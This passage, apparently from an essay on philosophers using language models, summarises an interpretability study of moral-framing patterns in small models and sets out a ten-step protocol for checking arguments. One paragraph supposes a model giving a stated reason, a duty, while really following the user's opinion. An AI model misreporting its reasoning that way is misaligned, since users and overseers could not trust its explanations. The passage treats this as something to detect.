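Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and patterns in these numbers sometimes correspond to recognisable features. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for such patterns in three models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Shi asked about everyday situations in two ways, either mentioning a social rule and asking whether an action was acceptable, or asking the model to consider the action's effects on the people involved.

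Shi found one pattern that tracked whether the question was about rules or consequences, and another that tracked whether the action was acceptable. The two were almost unrelated in all three models. Strengthening the first pattern changed the judgements of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, more than twice as much as random changes did, so the pattern can affect the answers. But removing the two patterns had little selective effect, which suggests that the model can also reach its judgements in other ways.

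The first pattern probably has little to do with moral reasoning. It identified the type of question perfectly when test questions were phrased like the training examples, but it was right for only 19 of 32 newly written questions (59.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, and a simple program that looked for keywords was right for 75%. The pattern also didn't predict which kind of reasoning the model used when the question was neutral. Shi concludes that the patterns show sensitivity to how a question is framed, and avoids calling them utilitarian or deontological.

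Better tools for examining a model's internal activity could help detect reasoning that the model writes only to justify a verdict it has already reached. If a model cited a duty as its reason but its internal activity showed that it was following the user's opinion, a reader would know not to treat the verdict as an independent judgement. Even a perfect tool would show only how the model reached its answer. A model that did weigh consequences, as it claimed, could still be wrong to judge the dispute that way.

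Shi's results may not carry over to larger models, which could organise this information differently. Most philosophers also can't inspect the internal activity of the strongest models, because the companies that build these models don't release them.

### A protocol for checking an argument

A philosopher can combine the more practical checks in the following steps, which deal first with the model's habits, then with logic and translation, and finally with the premises.

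| Step | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down your own view and your reasons before asking a model. | Drifting towards the model's view without noticing |
| 2. Ask for an assessment in several new conversations. Reverse the order of the options in some, and don't say which side you favour. | Answers that depend on order, chance or your opinion |
| 3. Write the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, then formalise it. | Unstated premises and words that change their meaning |
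| 4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to put the formal version back into English. | Mistranslation |
| 5. Run the proof assistant and list every axiom the proof uses. | Invalid steps and invented axioms |
| 6. Search for an example in which all the premises are true. | Premises that contradict each other, like Gödel's axioms |
| 7. Break the argument on purpose and repeat steps 3 to 5. | A translator that repairs bad arguments |
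| 8. Ask models from different companies for objections instead of verdicts. | Objections that one model leaves out |
| 9. Send a plain version to reviewers who hold different theories, without naming the author. | Implausible premises and unfair descriptions of opposing views |
| 10. Decide which claim to give up, and explain why without mentioning what any model concluded. | Accepting a verdict without understanding the reasons |

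In step 6, the example should satisfy the premises of an argument for a particular conclusion. No example can satisfy all four claims of the mere addition paradox, because the paradox is that they conflict.

Suppose a philosopher applies the protocol to this argument: A+ is not worse than A, B is better than A+, and "at least as good as" is transitive, so B is better than A. A faithful formalisation fails at step 5 because the conclusion doesn't follow. A search for counterexamples finds a case where A is incomparable with both A+ and B. If the philosopher adds the premise that any two populations are comparable, Lean accepts the proof.

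The reviewers in step 9 would then probably focus on the new premise. Some might defend it because people often have to choose between populations of different sizes, while others might agree with Parfit that many such comparisons are imprecise. The philosopher would have to decide who is right about comparability, a question the original wording had hidden.
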